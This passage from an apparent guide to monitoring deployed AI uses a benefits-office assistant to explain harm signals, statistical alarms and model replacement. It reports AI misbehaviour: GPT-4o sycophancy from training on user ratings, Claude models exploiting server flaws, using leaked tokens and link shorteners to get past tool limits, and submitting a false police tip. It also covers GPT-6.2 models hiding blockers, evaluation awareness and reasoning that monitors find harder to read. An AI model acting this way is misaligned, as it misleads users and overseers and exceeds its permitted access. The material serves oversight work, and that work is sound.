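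An average also gives every error the same weight. If the assistant asks for a payslip it doesn't need, the applicant may wait an extra week. If it wrongly recommends refusal and the caseworker agrees, a family may be unable to pay its rent. The office could count a wrongful refusal as, say, ten unnecessary requests for evidence. Its managers should set these weights, not the supplier, because the choice is a matter of policy.

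A single complaint can be a sign of harm, even without a measured rate or proof. For example, one letter from an applicant who lost a benefit because of a disability payment would justify a search for similar cases, even if the cause turned out to be a caseworker's typing error.

### Sources of harm signals and their delays

The office can get signals from at least seven sources. The delays below are rough guesses for the example.

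| Source | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks of outputs | Seconds to a day | Errors that the checker shares with the assistant |
| Caseworker overrides | Days | Errors that caseworkers accept |
| Complaints and appeals | Weeks to months | People who don't know the decision was wrong or can't face an appeal |
| Differences between groups | A week or more, depending on group size | Harm that affects all groups equally, and groups the office doesn't record |
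| Misuse patterns | Hours to months | Abuse spread over many accounts or organisations |
| Outside incident reports | Weeks to months | Harm that nobody has made public |
| Later outcomes, such as rent arrears | Months to years | People who have moved away |

Overrides are quick to count but hard to interpret. If they fall from 8% to 4% of recommendations, the assistant may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. The office can tell these apart by occasionally giving caseworkers old applications with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch. It has to keep these tests separate from live cases so that nobody receives a false decision.

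Differences between groups also need careful interpretation. The refusal rate for disabled applicants is available every week, but it can rise because more ineligible people applied. The rate of wrongful refusals is a much better signal, but calculating it requires knowing which decisions were correct. If the office compares 40 groups every week at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about two false alarms a week.

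To detect misuse, the office might look for the same forged payslip in many applications. It sees only its own applications, while a model developer can recognise one method across thousands of customers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes abuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and tries to estimate how much the models added to the speed, scale and depth of the attacks. A customer who relied on such reports might not learn of a method until many months after its first use.

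Public incident databases can alert the office to failures elsewhere. But a participant in NIST's workshops complained that their contents depend heavily on news coverage, and Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each database has its own criteria for inclusion. The databases can also be out of date. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry dated 1 September in an automated incident monitor, covers three break-ins by Claude models between April and July. Anthropic had disclosed these on 30 July, and it disclosed a fourth, from January, on 9 September.

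Later outcomes are closest to the harm, but they have many causes. Rent arrears may follow a wrongful refusal of a benefit or a lost job. A more specific sign of a wrongful refusal is that the person reapplies within three months and receives the benefit on the same facts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The table omits user ratings because they measure approval, which can increase as a system becomes more harmful. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

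Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared measures such as their ratings and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked it. The company gave more weight to the good test results than to the few testers' impressions, and released the update.

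By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thinks the problem came from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. This weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so OpenAI was judging the model in part by the same approval it had been trained to earn.

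Timing was also a problem, because a user rates an answer within seconds, but the result of an impulsive decision may take months to appear. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help, but someone can be satisfied for years with an assistant that confirms a mistaken belief.

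In the benefits office, caseworkers rate the system, but applicants are the ones at risk. Suppose caseworkers can type a note before they ask for a recommendation, and a new model version tends to agree with the note. Caseworkers will probably like this version, and they will override it less often. The office's ratings and override rate will then both improve, even though applicants have lost an independent check on caseworkers' first impressions.

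The supplier can test for sycophancy by sending each of the 500 reference applications twice, once with a note that the applicant looks eligible and once with a note that the applicant doesn't. Neither note contains evidence, so the recommendation should stay the same. If it changes for 15 applications with the old version and 45 with the new one, sycophancy has increased, regardless of the ratings.

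After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality, even when the A/B test looks good. It promised to announce even subtle updates, which matters to anyone monitoring a system built on a hosted model because OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance.

### Rare harm and false alarms

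Rare harms are hard to find even with a good checker. Suppose caseworkers catch nearly all of the assistant's mistakes, but 10 of the week's 10,000 applications still end in a wrongful refusal. An automatic checker has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of wrongful refusals, and a specificity of 98%, meaning that it correctly leaves 98% of the other applications alone. The week's flags are:

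real flags = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false flags = 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Of about 209 flags, only 9, or 4%, are real. Sound cases outnumber wrongful refusals 999 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false flags than real ones. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add one real flag, but raising the specificity to 99.8% would cut the total number of flags to about 29.

A list that is 96% false alarms can still be worth reading. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewers need about 52 hours for the whole list, or just under six hours per wrongful refusal. If they picked applications at random, they would need about 250 hours to find one wrongful refusal.

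The number of flags is a poor measure of how common the harm is. If wrongful refusals doubled to 20, the checker would raise about 218 flags instead of 209. The weekly number of false flags alone has a standard deviation of about 14, so nobody would notice the difference. The office has to count confirmed cases, which would rise from 9 to 18.

The targeted list contains only what the checker can detect. If the checker has no information about disability payments, it may miss every case that involves them. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample, which doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what harm looks like. But finding no wrongful refusals in a random sample doesn't rule them out. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in 300 cases is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so after finding none in 300, the office can only be 95% confident that the rate is below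 about 1%, which still allows about 100 wrongful refusals a week. The rule of three approximates this calculation by setting the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3 ÷ n when n random cases contain no events. A sample of 300 would miss all 10 wrongful refusals in the example about 74% of the time.

The office can combine the two reviews. Suppose reviewers check all 209 flagged applications and confirm 9 wrongful refusals, then check a random sample of 300 of the other 9,791 and find none. The office then knows of 9 wrongful refusals, and the random sample is consistent with up to about 98 more among the unflagged applications. If the random samples contain no wrongful refusals for ten such weeks, the upper limit on missed cases falls to about 10 a week, provided the rate has been stable.

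The office can save work by running the checker only on refused applications, since every wrongful refusal is among them. If 4,000 applications were refused, a checker with the same accuracy would raise about 89 flags, of which 9 would be real. If a random sample of 300 refusals contained no wrongful ones, the estimated upper limit on wrongful refusals would be about 40, instead of 100.

### Calibrating a language model as a judge

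The checker could be a second language model that reads each application, the rules and the decision, and judges whether the refusal was justified. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how such judges should work alongside human reviewers. Rao and colleagues note a warning in the literature that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of a live system. A model can read all 10,000 applications, but the office still has to find out how often it is right, which is known as calibrating it against people.

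At least two experienced reviewers should decide the same set of cases independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. If they disagree on 15% of cases, the written criteria are probably unclear, and a score for the judge would mean little until the office fixes the criteria. Overall agreement is also misleading when harm is rare, because a judge that never flagged anything would agree with perfect reviewers on 99.9% of the applications in the example.

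The office has to measure sensitivity and specificity on different cases. A random sample of 1,000 sound decisions is enough for a rough estimate of specificity, but 1,000 random applications would contain only about one wrongful refusal. To measure sensitivity, the office could collect 50 refusals that were overturned on appeal. If the judge flags 45 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. People who appeal are not typical of everyone wrongly refused, so sensitivity could be lower for the others.

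With both figures, the office can correct the judge's raw count:

estimated rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting the flagged rate for the judge's errors works well for common faults. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 12% of explanations for leaving out a required reason, the estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ 0.87, or 10.3%. If the specificity were 98%, the estimate would be 11.4%, which is close enough for most purposes.

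The correction is useless for wrongful refusals because they are so rare. In the earlier example, the judge flags 2.09% of applications. With a specificity of 98%, the formula gives the correct rate of 0.1%, but with 97.9% it gives a negative rate. A test on 1,000 sound decisions can measure specificity only to within about 0.9 percentage points, so the office can't tell which value is right. For rare harms, the office should use the judge to choose cases for people to confirm and count.

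A judge is also a pretrained model, so the supplier should pin its version and repeat the calibration after any change to the model, its instructions or the benefit rules. The supplier should also calculate the scores separately for important groups, because a judge that is 90% sensitive overall might miss half of the wrongful refusals in letters written in poor English.

### DriftGuard and harm-related drift

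Ordinary drift tests treat changes that matter the same as changes that don't. A team can instead set separate alarms for changes likely to involve harm. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DriftGuard* with a classifier that detects toxic online comments, where the most serious error is missing a toxic comment.

Their system compares new comments with a baseline using seven measures, and raises an alarm if any measure passes its limit. One tracks the text as a whole, using the Jensen-Shannon distance between the frequencies of short character sequences. Others track the classifier's uncertainty and attacks on people's identity, such as their religion or race. The most direct measure is the increase in toxic comments that the classifier misses, as a share of all comments.

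The team tested the system on two changes. In one, the classifier had learned from older comments in a dataset called Civil Comments and then had to judge comments from 2017. In the other, it moved from one dataset to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote partly to fool classifiers. These are the results for the main measures, with alarms in bold:

| Measure | Alarm level | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
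|---|---|---|---|
| Text as a whole | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Share of identity attacks | 0.005 | **+0.033** | No data |
| Classifier's uncertainty | 0.03 | +0.007 | **+0.219** |
| Average predicted probability of toxicity | 0.03 | −0.001 | **+0.141** |
| Missed toxic comments | 0.005 | **+0.012** | **+0.131** |

On Civil Comments, the text as a whole barely changed, yet identity attacks and missed toxic comments both increased. This supports using separate alarms. The DynaHate result is weaker evidence because the overall measure came close to a limit that the researchers had chosen themselves. With a limit of 0.25, the overall measure would have raised the alarm too.

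The alarms on Civil Comments also depended entirely on human labels. Counting missed toxic comments requires knowing which comments were toxic, and the identity measures used annotations that came with the dataset. The measures that needed only the classifier's output hardly changed. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could use delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead, but they did not test this. For the benefits office, the equivalent alarm would be a rise in confirmed wrongful refusals, which would again take work to find.

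After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains a small part of the classifier on 800 examples, mostly ones the classifier is likely to get wrong. This raised recall, the share of toxic comments the classifier caught, from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Retraining on 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and harmless comments, raised recall less, to 85.0% and 81.7%.

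Other figures in the paper make the gain on DynaHate look less impressive. The recall, accuracy and missed-comment rates together imply that the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged rose from about 63% to 71%. The comparison with random examples also seems to contain an error. According to the paper, the random examples led to lower recall but also to fewer missed toxic comments as a share of the total, which is impossible if both versions were tested on the same comments, as the paper states. The monitoring results don't depend on these figures, and they are more useful to the office, which can't retrain a hosted model.

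### Monitoring systems that act

So far, the benefits assistant has only made recommendations, which a caseworker can reject. Suppose the supplier gives it a tool that sends letters asking applicants for missing evidence. Nobody can recall a letter once it has gone, so the supplier has to check each tool call (the model's request to use the tool) before the software carries it out, rather than read the output the next day.

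The simplest checks are fixed rules about permissions. The assistant might be allowed to read case files but not change them, to write only to the applicant whose case is open, and to send one letter a day without approval. For every call, the log should also record which account or access key the software used and whether the action could be undone. Blocked attempts are also useful signals, especially if the model then tries another way to get the same result.

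A classifier can look for behaviour that no rule anticipated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets access to the internet. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But a classifier with 98% specificity would wrongly stop about 200 of every 10,000 proper letters, and an applicant whose letter never arrives could miss a deadline.

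Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the kinds of actions that monitoring has to catch. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. These actions occurred in the company's own tests and work, not in customers' products, but they affected real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

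Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which a local government had left working access tokens in the configuration of its online property map. Claude Mythos 5 found the tokens and used them to query the server directly. A monitor that checks only whether the model is using a permitted tool could classify this as an ordinary web request. A better rule would block any token that the operator hadn't issued. A list of approved addresses also offers little protection if the software doesn't check where a shortened link leads.

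Anthropic attributes most of these actions to persistence, in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false police tip was an exception. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It left the contact details blank and submitted the form. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

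A rule against submitting forms to sites outside an approved list would have stopped the tip. Noticing it afterwards was much harder, because the model had met no obstacle and the software had produced no error. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Most accounts say Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, though the company gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they had not known about the tip and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The practical damage was small because nobody had forwarded the tip to investigators, which was due to the police website's spam filter, not to Anthropic's monitoring.

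The order in which Anthropic searched may explain part of the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the company began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests. It then widened the review to other tests with internet access, where it looked first for severe incidents and only later for milder ones. That order makes sense when staff time is short, but it leaves the less serious cases undiscovered for longest. Rijo also points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or transcripts, so outsiders can't calculate how often such actions occur.

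Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case turned up there in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

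The scan found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A scan that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four cases also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually similar, and other kinds of incident could be harder to find.

Anthropic has since built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in the October report. The company already knew about these cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would block new ones. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

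A monitor can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which might reveal a plan to get around a restriction. This may become less useful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. The benefits office's supplier can't do that with a hosted model, so it has to rely mainly on permissions and on checking what the tools did.

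### Privacy and aggregated analysis

Many signs of harm appear only in the text of a conversation or a case file. A reviewer reading the file could quickly see that the assistant misread a disability payment, which a count of refusals can't show. But the same file may contain sensitive details, such as the name of a violent former partner. Rao and colleagues cite concerns that monitoring could expose such details, that the law may forbid sharing logs without consent, and that the timing and specifics of a system's actions could identify a user even if the log contains no name.

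Aggregated analysis is an attempt to learn from conversations without having staff read them. Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, is an influential early example. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a short description of each group. Analysts see a group's description and size only if the group is large enough that it is unlikely to identify anyone.

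This can reveal a pattern nobody had thought to look for, such as a sudden cluster of applicants who ask why their disability payment counted as income. But the steps that protect privacy also remove information, which Clio's developers called a trade-off between privacy and granularity. If the program hides groups of fewer than 50 cases, the 10 wrongful refusals a week will never appear, even if they all have the same cause. A summary that leaves out health details might also omit the disability payment that explains the refusals.

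Rao and colleagues contrast two approaches in later work. Some projects, including Clio and a subsequent study of how people use ChatGPT, publish only aggregated results. Other tools are meant to run entirely inside the developer's or deployer's organisation, where other safeguards protect the data. The second approach allows more detail but requires more trust in the organisation. Clio's developers warned that their findings might not apply to other AI systems, so the benefits office would learn little about its own applicants from a developer's summary of how people use its model.

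Some of the office's staff are already allowed to read applications, so having a few of them review the 209 flagged cases and 300 random ones adds little privacy risk, if the office records who opened each file and why. Sending all 10,000 files to another company's model to judge adds much more, even though no person reads them. The office could reduce that risk by running an open-weight judge on its own machines, or by sending only the refusals, with names and addresses removed.

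## Deciding how often to check, when to act and how to replace a model

NIST suggests monitoring a pretrained model "continually", but the benefits office can't afford to have people check everything all the time. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency as an open question. The office has to decide how often to check each signal, based on how quickly a fault could do damage and how much a check costs.

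### What "continuous" monitoring can mean

Continuous monitoring can mean checking every request. This suits checks that software can do in a fraction of a second, such as confirming that a scan produced text or that the request contains the current edition of the rules. More thorough checks take a lot of computing power when run on every request. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI added a 20% computing overhead for safety monitoring when it released its GPT-6 Astra model.

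Checks that need a person have to use samples, usually on a schedule. Other checks are most useful straight after an event, such as a new model version or a change in the law. The office might choose this schedule:

| Signal | When to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blank scans, outdated rules, forbidden tool calls | Every request | The check is cheap, and a fault can affect every application |
| Signs that the hosted model has changed | Several times a day, at varying times | The tests use few tokens, and some faults last only hours |
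| Score on the 500 reference applications | Weekly, and before and after each software release | The supplier can rerun them automatically |
| Accuracy of real recommendations | A random sample of 400 a week | Reviewers have to decide each case |
| Wrongful refusals in small groups | Every three months, with individual complaints read at once | A week has too few cases to compare |
| Expected answers in the tests | The day a benefit rule changes | Old answers would hide the fault |

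The interval between checks limits how much damage a fault can do before anyone looks. If a fault adds 100 wrong recommendations a week and is equally likely to start on any day, it will have added an average of 50 by the next weekly check, or about 217 by the next monthly check.

Checking accuracy more often helps much less, because the number of reviewed cases stays the same. A weekly sample of 400 cases is 80 per working day. With an error rate of 8%, a typical day has six or seven errors, and chance alone produces ten or more on about one day in ten.

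### Why a weekly test usually raises a false alarm

When nothing has changed, a weekly test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of raising no alarm. The chance that 52 independent tests all raise no alarm is 0.95^52, or about 7%, so the office has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is lower if the office compares every week with the same baseline sample, because the tests are then not independent. It is about 63% if the baseline sample is the same size as a weekly one. The expected number of false alarms is still 2.6 a year, but they tend to cluster, since an unusually good baseline makes many ordinary weeks look bad. Pooling all the cases so far and testing the total every week against a fixed rate doesn't solve the problem either. After 50 such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 32%.

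The office could use a Bonferroni correction and divide the 5% by 52, which gives an alarm level of about 0.1%. This keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm near 5%, but a moderate fall in accuracy may go unnoticed for weeks.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have long had the same problem. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of the American manufacturer Western Electric introduced the control chart, which plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement passes a fixed limit.

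Suppose the office knows from long experience that 8% of recommendations are wrong, so a sample of 400 has 32 errors on average. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.08 × 0.92), or 5.4 errors. Control charts usually set the limit at three standard deviations from the average, so the alarm goes off at 49 or more errors. If the error rate stays at 8%, a false alarm happens about once in ten years.

An alarm set at 49 errors is slow to detect a fall in accuracy. If accuracy falls from 92% to 89%, the average rises to 44 errors a week, so the alarm has only a 23% chance of going off each week and takes 4.3 weeks on average. An alarm at 42 errors, close to the 5% level, would detect the fall in about 1.5 weeks but would also raise 2.3 false alarms a year. If accuracy fell once a year, only about 30% of the alarms at 42 would be real, compared with about 90% of the alarms at 49.

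Projects that make many comparisons need even wider limits. The team that tracked log probabilities on commercial endpoints made nearly 16,000 comparisons between successive days. If the results had followed a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations would have produced about 20 false alarms, compared with the 37 changes the team reported. The team used a limit of 12 standard deviations, so those changes are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the team probably missed some smaller ones.

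A control chart judges each week separately. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, also takes account of earlier weeks. The office picks a value halfway between the normal 32 errors and the 44 it wants to detect, which is 38. Each week it adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts 38. If the total falls below zero, the office resets it to zero. With an alarm at 13, four weeks might look like this:

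| Week | Errors in 400 cases | Errors minus 38 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 43 | +5 | 5 |
| 3 | 45 | +7 | 12 |
| 4 | 42 | +4 | 16 (alarm) |

No week reached 49 errors, so the control chart would have raised no alarm. With these settings, the cumulative sum raises a false alarm about once in ten years, as the control chart does, but it detects a fall to 89% in about 2.8 weeks instead of 4.3, and a fall to 90.5% in about 11 weeks instead of 24.

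It is also more sensitive to a mistake in the baseline. If the normal error rate is really 9%, the total will reach 13 about every 29 weeks even though nothing has changed. This mistake is easy to make, because even eight weeks of reviews measure an 8% error rate only to within about 0.9 percentage points.

### Tests that allow a decision at any time

Managers don't always check results on schedule. After a critical newspaper story, for example, they may check every day and stop when they see something worrying. The stated error rate of an ordinary test then no longer holds, but some sequential tests remain valid no matter when they stop.

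One such test works like a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 8%. The office starts with an imaginary £1. For each reviewed case, it multiplies its money by 0.11 ÷ 0.08, or 1.375, if the recommendation was wrong, and by 0.89 ÷ 0.92, or 0.9674, if it was right. If the error rate is exactly 8%, the bets break even on average:

0.08 × 1.375 + 0.92 × 0.9674 = 1

A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the money then has at most a 5% chance of reaching £20, however long the office continues. Reviewers can therefore check the total after every case and raise an alarm if it reaches £20.

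If the error rate is 11% from the start, the alarm sounds after about 570 cases on average, or nearly a week and a half. But if the assistant first works normally for ten weeks, the £1 shrinks to about two billionths of a pound. If accuracy then falls, it will take another ten or eleven weeks to reach £20. The office could avoid this delay by starting a new test every month, but each test has its own 5% risk of a false alarm. The cumulative sum doesn't have this delay because its total can't go below zero, but occasional false alarms are unavoidable.

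The bet also has to suit the size of the increase in the error rate. If the rate rises only to 9%, this bet still loses money on average and will probably never trigger an alarm.

A cumulative sum is probably the better choice for the weekly reviews, which have no end date. The betting test suits the trial of a new model, which has a clear start and which managers may want to stop early.

### How many cases a comparison needs

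The charts treat the normal error rate as known. If the office instead compares two periods and has to estimate accuracy in both, it needs more cases. Seeing a fall from 92% to 89% with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting it, takes this many independent cases in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.89 × 0.11) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,500

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The expression in the second pair of brackets measures how much results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the fall in accuracy. At 400 reviews a week, each period would have to last almost four weeks. Because the formula squares the fall, detecting a fall half as large, from 92% to 90.5%, takes about 5,600 cases per period. With 500 cases per period, the office would detect the three-point fall only about 37% of the time.

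Similar cases add less information than independent ones. If reviewers take cases in batches of ten from the same caseworker, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.05, the required number of cases rises by 45%, to about 2,170.

Testing the old and new versions on the same applications can require far fewer applications than testing them on separate sets, because a difficult application is difficult for both. The comparison depends only on the applications that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If 4% of recommendations change from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by three points, and about 430 applications are enough to detect this with 80% power. If the shares are 8% and 5%, the fall is the same but the test needs about 1,130. If one version's success on an application were unrelated to the other's, the test would need about 1,500, and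 using the same applications would save nothing.

A model that gives different answers to identical requests makes pairing less effective. The supplier can reduce this problem by running each application several times. It should also replace some of the 500 applications every few months. If it keeps adjusting its instructions until the model gets those applications right, the score will rise without a similar improvement on real cases.

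### Matching the response to the evidence

In its chapter on the Manage function, NIST lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The benefits office needs more specific options:

| Response | What the office would do | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Repeat the test and read the failed cases | One alarm or one credible complaint |
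| Add human review | Have a second caseworker check refusals that involve disability payments | A few confirmed errors with the same apparent cause |
| Restrict use | Show no recommendation for foreign payslips | Confirmed errors concentrated in one kind of case |
| Roll back | Restore the previous instructions or model version | Better results from the old version on the same cases |
| Switch to a fallback | Use a second model or process applications by hand | Serious errors that a rollback doesn't fix |
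| Withdraw | Stop using the assistant permanently | Harm above the agreed limit and no workable repair |

The evidence needed before acting should depend on the consequences of acting by mistake. A second review of the 400 weekly applications that involve disability payments would take about 100 hours at 15 minutes each, while switching off the assistant would add 1,670 hours of work. A suspicion can justify the review, but switching off the assistant needs much better evidence unless the harm is severe.

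The office doesn't have to go through the responses in order. One confirmed case of the assistant sending an applicant's medical letter to another applicant should be enough reason to disable the letter tool that day.

An organisation must decide in advance who has the authority to take each step. NIST suggests that organisations document how they delegate authority and name the teams that will respond. In the benefits office, a duty manager could add reviews or restrict use immediately, including at weekends. The supplier could reverse its latest release and tell the office the same day. A senior official, with a named deputy, would decide whether to switch to the fallback or withdraw the assistant. None of them should have to wait for a committee. OpenAI, for example, began to correct its GPT-4o update on a Sunday night.

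Conflicts of interest can also delay a response. A manager who is judged on keeping the backlog short has a reason to keep the assistant running, so the official who handles appeals should also be able to restrict it.

A rollback prevents new errors but doesn't correct old decisions. If the office refuses 4,000 applications a week and a fault lasts three weeks, it may have to search 12,000 refusals for wrongful ones. Logs that link every recommendation to a model and software version make this search much smaller.

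A fallback also needs testing before an emergency. A second model has its own errors, so the supplier should run the reference set on it regularly. NIST recommends considering non-automated methods. To stay able to work without a model, the office could have caseworkers decide a random 200 applications a week without seeing a recommendation. At ten extra minutes each, this would add about 33 hours of work a week, but it would keep the caseworkers in practice and provide decisions that the assistant didn't influence.

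The office should also decide in advance when each restriction will end. A week of good results is weak evidence that the problem has been fixed, so the supplier should show that the cases that failed now succeed, and that a sample of similar new cases does too.

### What to test before replacing a model

Even with version pinning, the supplier will have to replace the model when the developer retires it. The supplier should start with the developer's test results, which can suggest what to check.

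OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under "Blocker Deception".

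A similar change could be serious for the benefits office. If an applicant's payslip is unreadable, the assistant should tell the caseworker. A version that recommends refusal without mentioning the payslip might score just as well on the reference set, because every document in it is readable.

The supplier could test for this with 100 applications that each have a missing or blank attachment. If the old version mentions the problem in 96 of them and the new one in 85, the supplier could add an instruction to list every unreadable document, then run the 100 applications again. It can't assume that OpenAI's instructions will help, because they are in Codex and the supplier's software calls the model directly. It should also rerun all its other tests, since an added instruction can have side effects. For example, Anthropic's length limit lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

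Similar scores may also be less reassuring than they look. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and therefore reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That conclusion is debatable, but it is a good reason to test a new version on real applications as well as on the reference set.

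### Parallel running and gradual release

In parallel running, the supplier sends every application to both versions but shows caseworkers only the old version's recommendation. This is fairly cheap. The Next Web gives GPT-6 Astra's launch prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a week of 10,000 applications would cost $1,800 if each application used 8,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output.

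Reviewers can concentrate on cases where the old and new versions disagree. Suppose there are 600 such applications in a week. Reviewers decide a random 200 of them without knowing which version made which recommendation. They find the new version right in 110 cases, the old one right in 70 and neither right in 20. The difference is 40 in 200, or 20%, so the new version would get about 120 more of the 600 right. The 95% margin of error is about 77 applications, so the improvement is probably real but could be as small as 43 applications a week.

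The reviewers should then look separately at applications that the old version would grant and the new one would refuse, to find any new wrongful refusals. Parallel running also can't reveal errors that both versions make, or how caseworkers will react to the new explanations.

Gradual release can show how they react. The supplier might use the new version for a random 5% of applications in the first week, then 25%, then all of them. The first week would cover 500 applications, which is too few to measure a small change in accuracy but enough to find common failures. For example, if none of the 500 produces a blank screen, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of applications would.

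At 25%, 2,500 applications a week go to the new version and 7,500 to the old one. If reviewers check 750 from each group every week, they will reach the 1,500 they need per version in two weeks. Because both groups come from the same weeks, a factory closure or a new law affects both, which makes this comparison more reliable than one between March and June. The supplier should keep each applicant on the same version throughout, so follow-up letters don't mix the two.

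A developer's staged release doesn't replace this. The Next Web reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited group of organisations and, within days, to paying ChatGPT users. Such a release may reveal general faults, but those users are unlikely to find out how the model handles benefit applications.

### Setting a new baseline

After the switch, the office needs a new baseline from its own cases. Published scores are a poor substitute, partly because they can change. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's published hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours on launch day. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, so the older model's published rate went from about three times the new model's to nearly five times. OpenAI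 said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. A supplier who had copied the first figure would have had the wrong baseline within hours.

The office should reset the cumulative sum to zero and recalculate its alarm limits, because the new version may have a different normal error rate. It should also keep the baseline from launch. If it accepts a new version whenever accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point, and compares each version only with the one before, four replacements could reduce accuracy from 92% to 88% without raising an alarm.

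## What the developer can see and what the deployer can see

The checks and responses described so far need information and powers that no single organisation has. The benefits office knows which refusals it has had to reverse, but it relies on the developer to change the model, and the developer doesn't know about those refusals unless someone reports them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same split in general terms. Developers know their models' limitations and known failures but not how customers will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically skilled, yet they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs.

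For the benefits assistant, the split looks roughly like this:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
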